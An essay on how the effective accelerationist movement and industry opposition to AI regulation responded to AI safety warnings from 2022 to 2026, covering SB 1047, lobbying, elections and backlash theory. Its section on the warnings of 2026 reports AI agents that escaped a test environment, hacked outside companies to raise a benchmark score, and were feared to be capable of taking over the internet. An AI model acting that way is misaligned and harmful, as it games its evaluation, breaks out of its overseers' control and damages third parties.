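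Another commenter asked for more evidence, and Ngo replied, "No legible evidence jumps to mind". He considered himself one of the few people with strong social ties to both camps, and had formed many impressions that he could not easily demonstrate to others. Those impressions are some evidence, but someone in his position would mostly meet people who enjoy arguing about AI safety, and might miss those who turned against regulation for more mundane reasons, such as tax.

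### Would the fight have happened anyway?

The commenter who questioned Ngo most closely thought a clash was coming whatever anyone said about open source, because e/acc's supporters want the fastest possible progress towards AGI and most people in AI safety think that would be dangerous. The safety side could have avoided a quarrel only by never proposing a rule that might slow AI down, which would have meant giving up much of what it wanted. Sooner or later somebody would have proposed such a rule, and opponents could have rallied against it.

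Ngo thought this reasoning was far too weak to justify so much confidence. He agreed that pro-innovation feeling was widespread in Silicon Valley, but argued that it could have led people to many causes. Without AI safety as a convenient enemy, they might have followed someone like Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican politician who favoured innovation, opposed regulation and had no strong views on AI. Ngo also pointed out that technologists had disagreed with Democrats for about a decade before organising against them, so disagreement does not become a political fight by itself.

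That comparison also counts against him. If anger at Democrats was leading the technology industry to organise politically for reasons that had little to do with AI safety, then a rich and well-connected opposition was forming anyway. AI safety may have given it one of its targets without making it much larger.

A different commenter suspected that e/acc had looked for lasting disagreements with AI safety from early on, and that more tact about open source would only have slowed the conflict a little. The founding texts of 2022, which mock effective altruists and "AGI alarmists", support this. The same commenter doubted that anybody in AI safety could have kept tactless claims about open source out of the debate. As the commenter remembered it, Geoffrey Hinton had compared open release to giving everyone nuclear weapons, and nobody in AI safety controls what Hinton says.

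Ngo suggested designing proposals that would be useless in, say, 20 percent of the dangerous futures people worry about, because covering those too provokes a disproportionate reaction. He thought anyone who mainly expects disaster to come from a large lab or a government should ignore open source. A reader objected that open source did not mean small groups of hackers. Meta was the largest supplier of open-weight models, and its newest one rivalled the best closed models, so an exemption for open weights would have freed one of the world's biggest AI developers from the rules.

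### The first "come and take it"

The slogan dates from 1835, when settlers in Texas put it on a flag with a picture of a cannon that the Mexican army wanted back. The earliest reliably dated e/acc version hung at the San Francisco party of 6 November 2023, and it showed a neural network, not a GPU. According to DT Next, the party was called "Keep AI Open". The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party but says she disagrees* (2023) adds that a screen behind Grimes displayed the words "Liberate AI".

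Ngo was therefore right that e/acc's supporters had adopted open source as a cause before the politics of 2024. SB 1047 did not inspire the slogan, because the bill was introduced three months after the party, but earlier proposals could have. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked governments to track every GPU sold. On 30 October that year, a week before the party, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs.

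An older example may be an undated image with the words "COME AND TAKE IT" in a Know Your Meme gallery whose dated items run only to March 2023. If the image is as old as the items around it, it may have appeared before the pause letter, but somebody could have added it later. The same gallery has a joke that Beff Jezos posted on 14 December 2022 about e/acc's "Christian faction" blessing the GPUs before a training run. Bayeslord's line about melting GPUs was even older. GPUs were already a mascot of the movement when hardly anyone outside AI safety circles had suggested taking them away.

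The flags are therefore good evidence that e/acc's supporters were reacting to AI safety, but poor evidence that hostility to open source provoked them, because a person waving a flag about confiscated chips may only have heard that somebody wants to confiscate chips.

### The dispute over open-weight models

A developer who has published a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that for some powerful models expected soon, this risk might outweigh the benefits. In that case, they wrote, developers should withhold the weights, at least at first, and look for other ways to share access. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, published the paper in September 2023. Seger and colleagues wanted to preserve open release where it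 was safe.

Defenders of open weights answered that secrecy has dangers too. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the research group fast.ai, argues that if more people can study a model, more can find and counter threats, as has happened in computer security. The essay recommends regulating high-risk uses of AI and requiring developers to disclose what their models can do. Under this approach, a bank that uses AI to approve loans would have to follow lending rules, but the firm that trained the underlying model would not need permission to publish it.

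Others, such as Jeffries, were angrier. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he accused the "Ineffective Altruism movement" of joining "AI Doomsday cultists" to make companies keep their models locked away. He separately accused a few leading figures in AI of wanting licences so that nobody could compete with their companies. "They must be stopped," he wrote. This is close to the reaction Ngo described, and easier to check than a private conversation. But Jeffries also presented the fight as a return to old battles over open-source software, which had nothing to do with extinction.

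Andreessen's 2023 charge that campaigners for AI rules were helping big companies had some basis. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, one participant divided the lobbyists into pause, closed-source and open-source factions, and wrote that the first two had been closer to each other than to the third. Many people on the open-source side had no connection with e/acc. On a Lawfare podcast, Ben Brooks put effective accelerationists at one end of the debate and people who thought nobody should build the models under discussion at the other, and he also identified a third group. Researchers had also criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, three years before e/acc had a name.

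By early 2024 these people had a government decision to influence. Biden's order had asked officials to study open weights, and the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) began a public consultation. A speaker quoted in CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024) wanted to know whether limits on open release "would really mitigate those risks". The government had not decided to restrict anything, but a company whose business depended on free models had a good reason to send somebody to Washington.

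### An accelerationist lobby group

A few months before Ngo's post, some accelerationists had organised against alarm about AI. Alliance for the Future, a non-profit founded in Washington in early 2024, declares in its manifesto, "We have banded together to oppose the escalating panic around AI." Its *About Us* page lists Guillaume Verdon on its board and describes him as a founder of e/acc. This is better evidence for Ngo's thesis than the evidence he gave, because one of the original "twitter anons" helped to run a political organisation whose stated purpose was to oppose alarm.

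The alliance's founders objected to policy proposals as well as to panic about AI. They described a "well-funded opposition" that had called for "dystopian measures" and might "strangle AI in its crib". Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that by October 2023 the EA funder Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models, and several groups with EA funding were working on policy in the capital. So AI safety groups had organised in Washington first, and their opponents could say they were catching up.

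The rest of the manifesto is about older grievances. It blames decades of stagnation for the loss of the American dream, warns of censorship after a scandal over political bias in Google's Gemini model, and argues that restrictions would help America's adversaries. The alliance was also small. Its website names three board members, two policy specialists and an executive director who has since left. The campaign against SB 1047 had far richer participants.

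### SB 1047, from introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first proposed AI legislation in September 2023, in a bill that only stated an intention to legislate. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he said that the bill drew heavily on Biden's executive order and that he was acting because Congress had not.

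The version that senators considered in April applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and to models of similar ability. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains, a developer first had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". That meant making it much easier for someone to:

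- cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- do damage on the same scale through a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person;
- cause some other harm of comparable severity.

A developer that could not rule this out had to protect the model from theft, test it, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. It could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. Companies that rented out computing power had to identify any customer who bought enough to train such a model. The state's attorney general could sue over violations and even seek the deletion of a model's weights, a clause that e/acc supporters could point to if they feared the state might take something from them.

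A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. This was a particular problem for open-weight developers. Unlike a company that keeps its model on its own servers, they cannot control modifications once they publish the weights, so they would have had to vouch for what strangers might do with the model.

Wiener and his colleagues narrowed the bill over the summer. Tech Policy Press records the August amendments, and Ghaffary (2024) reports the cost thresholds at the time of the final votes.

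| | April 2024 | End of August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | No minimum | Over $100 million |
| Cost of fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) | No minimum | Over $10 million |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalty |
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | None of that kind |
| Attorney general | Wide powers before any harm occurs | Narrower powers before any harm occurs |
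| Duty on developers | Reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | Take "reasonable care" |

The state Senate approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Who opposed the bill, and why

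Trade associations were opposing SB 1047 by April, mostly over cost and competition. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argues that the bill would burden start-ups and people who build with open-source models. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent long letters to lawmakers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) summarises the industry's case as a defence of open source and start-ups. According to Fortune (2024), others feared regulatory capture, in which rules would protect a few large developers, and remembered that Sam Altman had asked Congress for regulation in May 2023.

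The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, saw the opposition as ordinary lobbying. It reported that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had led "an all-out campaign to kill SB 1047", and that a letter from members of Congress repeated many of the industry's arguments. Ghaffary noted that OpenAI, a16z and Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill by the time of the Assembly vote. Andreessen and Y Combinator's Garry Tan both supported e/acc, so the movement did have allies among the bill's opponents, but both men's firms would have had investments to protect even if nobody had invented the label.

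Some opponents of the bill did attack the warnings. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, publicised a statement by researchers who called AI risk forecasting unscientific and objected that the bill would harm research by discouraging open releases. KQED, a public broadcaster, opened its report with the pause letter and found that some prominent people in AI who had once raised safety concerns were dismissing such fears as science fiction now that they faced a bill.

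That change of mind suggests that the proposed law mattered more than the rhetoric. OpenAI is an even clearer case, because Altman signed the statement on extinction in May 2023 and his company was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed too, and Google still sent lawmakers its objections to the bill. Leaders of these companies had joined in the alarm, so horror at talk of extinction can hardly explain why the companies fought the bill. Signing the statement had few consequences for them. Under the June 2024 version of the bill, a developer that broke the law could have had to pay 10 percent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, which is $10 million and then $30 million for a model that cost $100 million.

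The alarm and the bill were still connected. The Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction, and its political arm was one of SB 1047's three sponsors. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement, both supported the bill, and Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a California State Senate press release. The bill does not list extinction among its harms, but legislative staff made extinction central to the case for the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "human extinction", and it repeats the phrase when praising the bill. Without the alarm of 2023, the bill that Ngo's libertarians disliked might not have existed.

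Newsom's stated reason was that the bill ignored whether an AI system "is deployed in high-risk environments", according to IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes*. He wanted rules to depend on how people use AI, much as fast.ai's essay had recommended. His stated reason did not concern whether fears about AI were reasonable.

### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

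On the day that Ngo published his post, a16z's founders, Horowitz and Andreessen, endorsed Donald Trump. In *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), they compared the two candidates' policies towards start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". Tax was the most important of their three main reasons for the endorsement, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024).

The Biden administration had proposed a 25 percent annual tax on very wealthy people's unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets they have not sold. A founder whose shares rose by $40 million on paper in a year could owe $10 million without having received any cash. Andreessen told listeners that this tax, which had no connection with warnings about AI, would make start-ups "completely implausible", and SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that he called it the "final straw".

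Crypto policy seems to have angered them most. In Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024), the reporter judged that they took it more personally than anything else, and quoted Andreessen on "a brutal assault on a nascent industry". Quartz reported that Horowitz complained of an "un-American crypto crackdown". Fraud by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, gave regulators another reason to be strict with the industry, but his role here was as a crypto executive rather than as someone warning about AI.

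Only the third reason, AI, could owe much to the alarm. Biden's order reflected fears of catastrophe, but also concerns about discrimination, privacy and jobs. According to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024), though, the two investors complained that the administration's moves on AI and crypto had helped established companies at the expense of new ones. Andreessen had made the same complaint in his June 2023 essay. He was plainly furious about the alarm that summer, and it may have affected his view of Democrats. But even without the alarm, he and Horowitz would have had two other strong reasons to endorse Trump.

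Axios also mentions that a16z announced in late 2023 that its partners would start donating to politicians who favoured "advancing technology". The partners decided to enter politics before SB 1047 existed, but after the pause letter and at about the time of Biden's order.

Other investors with different views about AI also backed Trump. Peter Thiel, one of them, had once been an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and wrote on Twitter in August that California should probably pass SB 1047. Technology investors' turn to Trump overlapped with the opposition to AI safety, but people could take either position without the other.

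### Softer proposals and louder politics

SB 1047 is a rough test of Ngo's advice to leave gaps. In June the Assembly committee's staff assured the "open source community" that developers would not have to build a kill switch into models that other people download. By the end of August Wiener had exempted cheaper models and dropped both the perjury clause and the proposed new regulator. The trade associations still opposed the bill. On 23 August, after the main concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it, and asked for a national approach instead. Votes against the bill in the state Senate rose from one to nine.

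Perhaps the concessions came too late, after opponents had formed their impressions. Business lobbies are also a poor guide to the people Ngo had in mind, such as libertarian engineers who would not have opposed a gentler bill and who don't sign chamber of commerce letters. Still, much of the organised opposition of 2024 came from groups that would probably have fought any expensive state law.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* with nearly the opposite proposal, that people in AI safety should get better at winning power struggles, and admitted that this would be uncooperative. A later reviewer on LessWrong accepted Ngo's factual statements but scored the post at zero because, in the reviewer's view, he had underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid. The reviewer argued that Americans have sorted themselves so thoroughly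 into two camps that any issue that becomes prominent will divide them, however politely its advocates behave. Only deep changes to the electoral system, such as proportional voting, could prevent this, according to the reviewer. On this view, people in AI safety face a trade-off, because they need attention to get laws passed but attention brings polarisation.

If the reviewer is right, Ngo was wrong about the remedy, but raising the alarm still has a downside. However, the fight over SB 1047, California's most prominent AI dispute of 2024, does not fit the theory very well because it divided Democrats rather than setting them against Republicans. Wiener, Newsom and the best-known members of Congress who opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, were all Democrats.

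In Washington, by contrast, party lines were starting to matter. The Daily Herald reported that Jacob Helberg, who led an influential technology lobbying group, was working with associates on an executive order that would dismantle Biden's AI rules if Trump won the presidency. The group had grown out of American nationalism and rivalry with China, and its biggest success so far was a law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned.

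## The pro-acceleration camp in 2025 and the larger alarm of 2026

Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. People who wanted AI developed faster now had allies in the White House, though few of these allies called themselves effective accelerationists. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies' own staff and chief executives raised a much larger alarm than the one in 2023. The 2026 alarm provides a second case for studying how warnings about AI affect the pro-acceleration camp.

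### What the accelerationists of 2025 opposed

On 11 February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, the subject of a British summit in 2023. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He wanted to keep American AI ahead, avoid rules that could kill the industry, keep ideological bias out of AI systems, and make sure workers benefited. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a big, established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might benefit the company more than the public.

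Britain called its summit soon after the warnings of spring 2023, so Vance was in part rejecting that year's alarm. But much of his criticism was of European laws on privacy and online content, which are older than the alarm and have little to do with extinction.

Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it started with about $100 million and wants light regulation, with a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's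 super PACs set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The lobbying against SB 1047 a year earlier had much the same aim but less money.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made" and warning that its makers do not fully understand it. Sacks thought that predictions of disaster had failed and that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for "the accelerationists in the White House" and for some of Anthropic's rivals, but judged that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were sincere.

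Sacks's complaint is the clearest case of backlash against alarm in 2025, but Andreessen had made much the same charge in June 2023. Transformer reported that by April 2026 Andreessen was dismissing efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Leading the Future claimed by then to have raised $140 million.

### What became of e/acc

None of these people needed the e/acc label. In 2026, readers of the forum LessWrong argued over whether the movement still existed. The writer who started the discussion had seen a recent documentary that featured Beff Jezos heavily as a spokesman for AI optimism. The writer had also spoken to about three supporters, who all held different and unusual views. The writer suspected that other people were keeping e/acc alive, because it infuriates those who worry about AI, journalists want an opponent for balance, and trolls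 enjoy playing the villain.

One participant saw e/acc mostly as a backlash against fears of extinction, and thought its supporters had never tried to work out a consistent worldview, which would explain why its leaders seemed to believe different things at different times. Another attributed it to wider politics, especially right-wing irritation with moralising progressives. In this account, many supporters were already political rivals of the people who worried about AI, and instinctively took the opposite side when they first heard their argument. They thought machines were unlikely to rebel, but feared that their rivals would capture AI regulation and use it to stay in power.

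Others called e/acc a brief meme that had died. One of them wrote that London once had large meetups, but only smaller gatherings under other names remained. Someone suggested that supporters had too little to do beyond posting on Twitter, and otherwise behaved like anybody else in the technology industry. In this view, a movement has to give its members work that feels important if it is to outlive its first excitement.

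People who sympathised with e/acc objected. One said that it looked dead only because it had no centre and many supporters didn't use the name. Several argued, without mentioning any opponent, that if extinction is very unlikely, AI should arrive as soon as possible, because every year of delay means more deaths from diseases it could help to cure. Someone could reason this way without having heard a warning about AI, but they would have no need to argue for speed unless others were proposing delay.

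Most of the participants were outsiders to the movement, relying on memory, on a forum where concern about AI is normal. They could also all be partly right, each about different supporters. The suspicion about journalists and critics complicates the view that e/acc was a harm caused by alarm. If worried people helped keep the movement famous by being annoyed with it, they may also have overestimated how much opposition they had created.

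Retellings have simplified the story of e/acc's founding. In *P(doom)*, an opinion article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) writes that Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon launched e/acc as a direct rejection of "doomer" effective altruists. But Andreessen only adopted the label later, and AI safety plays a smaller part in Verdon's own accounts.

Mathur also thinks e/acc moved to the front of the AI debate in August and September 2026, which seems to contradict those who say it died. But his examples are calls for rapid AI growth from Trump and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. They show that a policy succeeded, and neither man needed e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics or its Twitter label to support that policy.

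### The warnings of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said he had felt the breach "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

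A week later, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field.

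On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed an open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and about a hundred more joined later. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their request was milder than that of the 2023 pause letter. They wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not ask anyone to change pace yet, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

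In the second week of September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. More senior people had said similar things to far smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the views of three resignation posts: Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million; Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, reached about one million in two days; and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under control, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

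Politicians from both parties responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

Amodei published his own call to slow down on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The escaped OpenAI agents had also behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that:

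- each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that they comply.

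Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, though Musk had already signed the pause letter in 2023.

Amodei still thought that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compared studying them for such dangers to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two. If he is right, the 2023 alarm came before researchers could do much with the time it asked for, so whatever opposition it created, it achieved less than a later warning might have. Supporters of the pause letter could answer that its signers also wanted regulators and shared safety rules, which take years to set up.

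### Who objected, and how soon

| Warning | Date in 2026 | Prominent hostile response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | 28 July | The White House escalated its attacks on 14 September | 48 days, with other warnings in between |
| Coxon's resignation | Second week of September | Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a "psyop" | Days |
| Amodei's first essay | 12 September | Trump's posts on 14 September | Two days |
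| Amodei's second essay | November | Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" | Weeks at most |

The employees' statement seems to have provoked much less anger than what followed. It was dry, and its signers asked the government for help without accusing anyone. Coxon's post reached far more people and came when many politicians were campaigning. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his co-hosts on the "All In" podcast linked the uproar to election season and to the growing threat that open-source AI posed to established companies.

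On Monday 14 September Trump wrote six posts on Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026), he described opponents of AI and data centres as "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He repeated the message by phone to thousands of executives and investors at a Los Angeles conference, where Huang took his call on stage.

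Trump's officials then singled out effective altruism (EA). By the next day the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, as saying that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with EA ties. On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes these posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

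The American military's social media staff were now mocking EA much as e/acc's founders had in 2022. They may have learned it from e/acc, since Andreessen and other e/acc admirers were close to the administration, but EA's ties to Anthropic's early staff and funders would have made it an obvious target anyway. Neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has claimed to be an effective altruist. Peter Singer, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, objected to the caricature in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", a jibe at their concern for animals that has nothing to do with AI.

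Some of Amodei's critics wanted more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not trust the AI industry to police itself, especially when led by the head of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. Counting every attack on Amodei as accelerationist backlash would therefore exaggerate the backlash.

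The administration was also less hostile in practice than in its posts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and said a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps similar to his first proposal. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how quickly AI could improve itself, but again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Sacks dismissed even this proposal as regulatory capture, the charge he had made against Clark thirteen months earlier.

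### More alarm, but more organised opposition?

The warnings of 2026 clearly provoked people, including Trump, who named Amodei two days after Amodei's essay appeared. But Trump and Sacks had already opposed AI regulation for more than a year, and the alarm seems to have made existing opponents louder without creating many new ones.

Leading the Future began eleven months before the employees' statement, so the 2026 alarm cannot have created it. It could be a delayed effect of the 2023 alarm, through the state bills that followed, but by the time the group began, its donors also had much larger investments in AI to protect.

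Leading the Future apparently did not spend more freely after the summer, which counts against the idea that alarm brings in money for the opposition. In June it had spent more than $8.1 million against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the November general election Leading the Future spent only about $10 million nationwide, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

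Pro-acceleration donors may have decided their money was doing harm. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reported shortly before the vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races went to losers, though about $170 million of their $250 million came from crypto. Democrats won control of Congress, so some of these Republicans would have lost whatever voters thought about AI. Most Republicans whom Public First supported also lost.

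Voters, too, were reacting to more than talk of extinction. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives the main role to anger about data centres, which use a lot of electricity and land. Lichtenberg dates the turn in public opinion on data centres to February and March 2026, months before the escaped agents or Coxon. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among people's concerns about AI. Coxon may have reached so many people because they were already angry with the industry for other reasons.

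In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast, more than three weeks after Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax and blamed Democrats for it. This is some evidence against the theory that any prominent issue will soon divide Americans by party, although three weeks may be too short for a fair test. The poll can't show how many people the warnings had persuaded, because people angry about electricity bills and jobs could give the same answer.

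The alarm of 2026 arose in different circumstances from that of 2023, and was not just a larger repeat of it. AI had become far more capable, and worried people could now cite an actual break-out. AI also made up more of the stock market, and the warnings sent shares down. Trump was about to receive China's president, Xi Jinping, and argued that a slowdown would give up America's lead. He also had an election to fight in seven weeks. He could have attacked Amodei for any of these reasons, and probably had several.

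The alarm also won people over. In July, when Altman began to talk about pacing AI, Axios described him as a leading proponent of acceleration. He endorsed Amodei's call in September, and in October he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman, his company's president, was still one of Leading the Future's biggest donors.

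## What research on backlash says about the cost of alarm

Some of the people who attacked Dario Amodei in September 2026 were already opponents, so his warning did not cause all of their hostility. The opposition an alarm causes is the difference between the opposition that arose and the opposition that would have arisen without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so researchers have to estimate it from theory, experiments and similar cases. Most of the useful work concerns other subjects, such as climate change and gay rights.

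### A worked example

Suppose we rate the strength of the opposition to AI safety, including its size, money and influence, from 0 to 100. In this invented example, opposition stands at 40 when some scientists raise an alarm and reaches 80 two years later. Without the alarm it would have reached 60, because the industry was growing and had more to lose from regulation. The alarm therefore added 20 points to the opposition.

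Comparing only before and after would overstate the harm done by the alarm, putting it at 40, while concluding that the alarm did no harm because the opposition was always there would understate it.

The alarm may also have won support. If support for AI safety reached 70 points and would otherwise have reached 40, the alarm added 30. Subtracting the 20 points of opposition it also added leaves a net gain of 10. This assumes that a point of support matters as much as a point of opposition. If the opponents are richer or better connected, so that each of their points counts double, the added opposition counts as 40 and the result is a net loss of 10.

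The answer also depends on whether the alarm made the opposition larger or only brought it forward by a year.

| Strength of opposition | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the alarm | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Without it, if the alarm only brought opposition forward | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Without it, if the alarm made opposition larger | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the alarm only brought opposition forward, it adds 20 points of opposition in each of the first two years and none afterwards. If it made opposition larger, it adds 20 points every year. Even a temporary increase can matter. If legislators vote on a safety bill in year 2, the extra 20 points may defeat it, even though opposition would have been just as strong a year later without the alarm. If the important vote comes in year 4, the early opposition does no harm unless the opponents used the extra time well.

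People living through these events can see only the top row, which is the same in both cases. So even with a perfect record of how e/acc and its political allies grew after 2023, no one could tell which case is true.

### When countermovements form

Sociologists call a movement that mobilises to oppose another a countermovement. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) uses David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's definition, in which a countermovement shares many of the first movement's concerns and makes "competing claims on the state". In their 1996 article, Meyer and Staggenborg argued that a countermovement is likely to appear when the first movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and the threatened group can find political allies.

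These conditions fit e/acc's founding poorly. In May 2022 effective altruism had money and growing prestige, which could count as success, but people in AI safety had won no important laws and threatened few businesses. No politician was looking for accelerationist allies. The founders asked little of the state beyond wanting would-be gatekeepers not to interfere.

By 2024 all three conditions held. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, threatened developers with penalties, and Donald Trump's campaign welcomed investors who disliked both. Alliance for the Future and the lobbyists against SB 1047 made demands of lawmakers, as countermovements do. Meyer and Staggenborg's account is therefore better at explaining how the opposition organised than why a few friends on Twitter came up with effective accelerationism.

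Alarm is not one of the three conditions, though it can help to bring them about. A warning might persuade a president, which is a sign of success, or lead to a bill that threatens somebody's interests. A warning that politicians ignore should provoke little organised resistance, which may be why the AI warnings of 2000, 2015 and 2019 drew sharp replies but no lasting movement. Speaking softly may not prevent backlash, because lobbyists who quietly obtained the same bill would threaten the same companies.

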